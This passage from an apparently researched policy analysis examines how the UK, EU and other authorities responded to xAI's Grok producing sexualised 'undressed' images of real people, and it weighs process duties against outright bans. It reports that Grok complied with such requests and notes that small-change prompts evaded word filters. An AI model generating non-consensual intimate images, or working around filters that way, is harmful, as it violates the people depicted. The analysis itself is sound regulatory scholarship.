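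Many of the successful requests asked for a small change, such as opening two shirt buttons or making a dress transparent. A filter that looks for words like "naked" would miss these. But in June, researchers told *WIRED* that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

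### Risk reports without Grok

British law required X to assess any significant change to its service before making it, and EU law required X to assess any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks before launching it. X had also published three annual reports on systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of them mentioned Grok. According to Fontana and colleagues, Grok became part of X only in December 2024, so the omission is most serious in the latest report.

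AI Forensics points out that X's reports described generative AI as a significant source of risk without naming Grok. The safeguards listed in the reports included software to detect content that broke X's rules, hash matching for known abusive images, and labels for misleading synthetic media. These safeguards suit fakes that people make elsewhere and upload to X, not pictures that Grok has just made.

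Vergnolle also found that X's reports treated child protection mainly as a matter of age checks, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The yearly audits did not prevent this.

Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", and that X had to assess it in both cases. X may object that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle's view seems right for the Grok account, which posts its pictures directly into X's threads, but it is less obviously right for Grok's own website.

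### Two investigations without a finding

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and sent X legally binding demands for information the following week. It was examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether its safeguards were adequate. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images because of the gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. It was, however, considering a case about age checks for pornography.

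Ofcom narrowed the investigation on 14 October, according to an update in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Staff had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside the duties on children to concentrate on illegal content. The fix was an improvement achieved without a fine, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. As of that update, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out a case against X. It hoped to publish more before the end of the year.

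The European Commission announced the EU case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence. It is also investigating whether X sent it a separate risk report before launching those functions. The case was still pending when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

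The Commission's other cases suggest that a quick decision is unlikely. Its investigation of Meta over scam advertisements took about 31 months to reach preliminary findings. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive around August 2028. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the €120 million fine against X in December 2025 followed a two-year investigation. With the US Justice Department's support, X is asking the EU's General Court to annul that fine. It would probably contest a decision on Grok as well.

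### Blocks, prosecutions and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia responded to the images themselves by temporarily blocking Grok. Regulators can impose a block without reviewing a risk assessment, but it stops every lawful use of the chatbot. It also protects people only from users in the same country, so someone in London could still have asked Grok to create an undressed image of a woman in Jakarta.

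Other responses targeted the users who typed the requests. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. British law already made it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, and from 6 February it was also a crime to create or request one.

Some cases target the companies, including California's investigation of xAI. Vergnolle cites a legal complaint alleging that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and also cites accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February. That inquiry covers Grok's development as well as its use, so it can reach the standalone service that Ofcom could not. The new British offences for abuse tools and the EU ban on systems that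 make such images came later, and the EU ban has applied only since 2 December.

### Comparing the two routes

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok two weeks after the editing feature appeared, while Ofcom and the Commission have worked for most of a year without publishing a finding about it. The blocks were fast mainly because officials could impose them before having to justify them. A law could let regulators do the same when a company hasn't produced a risk assessment. Article 70 of the Digital Services Act already lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, whereas Ofcom has to ask a court to block a site and says the law sets a high bar.

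It is also unclear which pressure led X to act. X introduced its first restriction on the day Ofcom's deadline expired, and its second two days after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that victims were protesting in public by then, and that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. No authority had proved anything against X yet, so the threat of action may have mattered more than the kind of rule behind it.

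The process duties in the EU's Digital Services Act can cover the bikini pictures on X even where they are lawful, because X has to assess the risk of gender-based violence and harm to well-being as well as illegal content. The EU ban generally does not cover such pictures, which may have made up a large share of the January images. AI Forensics points out, however, that the Act did not cover Grok's website and mobile apps, which could produce far more explicit images. The ban covers those images wherever a system makes them.

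Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts that adding chatbots to the British Act will help much, because the Act's risk assessment duties focus on how easily and widely content spreads. This is a strong objection for private chats, but it matters less for X, where Grok's pictures were public as soon as it generated them.

Part of the Commission's case looks easy to prove, since it depends on whether X sent a report before launch. X can still dispute whether Grok's features had a "critical impact" on its risks, and proving that its safeguards were inadequate will take longer. Under the new EU ban, an inspector would have needed only ordinary requests to show a violation, since AI Forensics found that users had not needed any tricks. That finding would also make it hard to argue that the images were unforeseeable. Prosecuting a user requires evidence of other facts,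 including who typed the request and whether the person shown had agreed.

A fine under either process regime goes to public funds rather than to victims. Removal rules help victims more, but they also have gaps. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, bikini pictures were unlikely to qualify under the US Take It Down Act. The Act's removal deadline also did not apply until May.

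Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X that shows how much the threat behind a removal rule matters. X removed none of the intimate images that researchers reported through its form for non-consensual nudity within three weeks of the reports, but it promptly removed those they reported as copyright violations.

### Better enforcement or a clearer ban?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. In X's case, the argument for enforcement is persuasive. The Digital Services Act already required X to study its risks, and anyone who tried a few obvious requests before launch would have found the problem. The Commission could have noticed that X's latest report discussed generative AI but left out X's own chatbot, and it could have demanded an explanation months before the editing feature was released.

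A third process duty went largely unused. xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the AI Act's code of practice. According to AI Forensics, this committed xAI to identifying risks from child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics wanted the AI Office to investigate, but the office could not enforce the Act's duties on model providers until August.

Better enforcement of the Digital Services Act would still not have applied to the standalone Grok. It would also have needed earlier access to evidence, which X has resisted. X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for public data under the Act and, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images.

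Supporters of a ban can reply that if supplying an unsafe generator had been illegal in December 2025, the Commission would not have needed to argue about the quality of a risk report. This is plausible, but an authority would still have had to test Grok, hear xAI's defence and decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. That might have taken weeks rather than years, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

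Bans on users' conduct were already in force and did not prevent the flood of images. One reason may be that enforcement against repeat offenders can prevent only some cases. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, of whom 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 857 cases. Permanently banning every user after a first offence would therefore have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45 percent, even if nobody had opened a new account.

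In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a clear prohibition discourages people. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums for 48 weeks. They used the volume of other pornography on each forum to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the law and the closure. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three, and they found no sign that the forums were taking deepfakes down.

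The study weakens the idea that passing a ban is enough. It is weaker evidence about a ban that an authority enforces against a large company, because the forums faced little enforcement and the Act's removal duty had not begun. Anonymous forums can also ignore a law more easily than X can, because X could lose advertisers, subscribers and its place in the app stores.

The Grok case partly supports both approaches. The existing duties covered the part of the scandal that took place on X, but regulators used them too late. A ban would have closed the gap in coverage of the standalone app, but it might have missed many of the pictures that started the outcry.

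### Why Grok was an easy case

Grok's images were unusually easy to study because its account posted them in public. Researchers could sample 20,000 images or 2 million conversations without help from X. If Grok's private chats had encouraged the same number of people to kill themselves, outsiders might have learned of it only from bereaved families.

Most people can also recognise a sexualised picture at a glance. Even so, when three members of Fontana's team graded the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. Graders would surely disagree more often about whether a response encouraged suicide or was politically biased.

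Refusing to undress people in photographs also takes little of value away from a chatbot's users. Refusing to discuss suicide would take away much more, so X's ability to reduce the bikini pictures within days does not mean that a regulator could demand equally quick results for conversations about suicide.

Grok is a poor test of how either approach treats a careful company. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and Indicator reports that Musk had complained about restrictions on its image generation. A company that released such a feature without serious safeguards would violate almost any rule. The choice between process duties and output rules is harder when a company has tested its model thoroughly and the model still produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. The Grok case offers no evidence on that situation.
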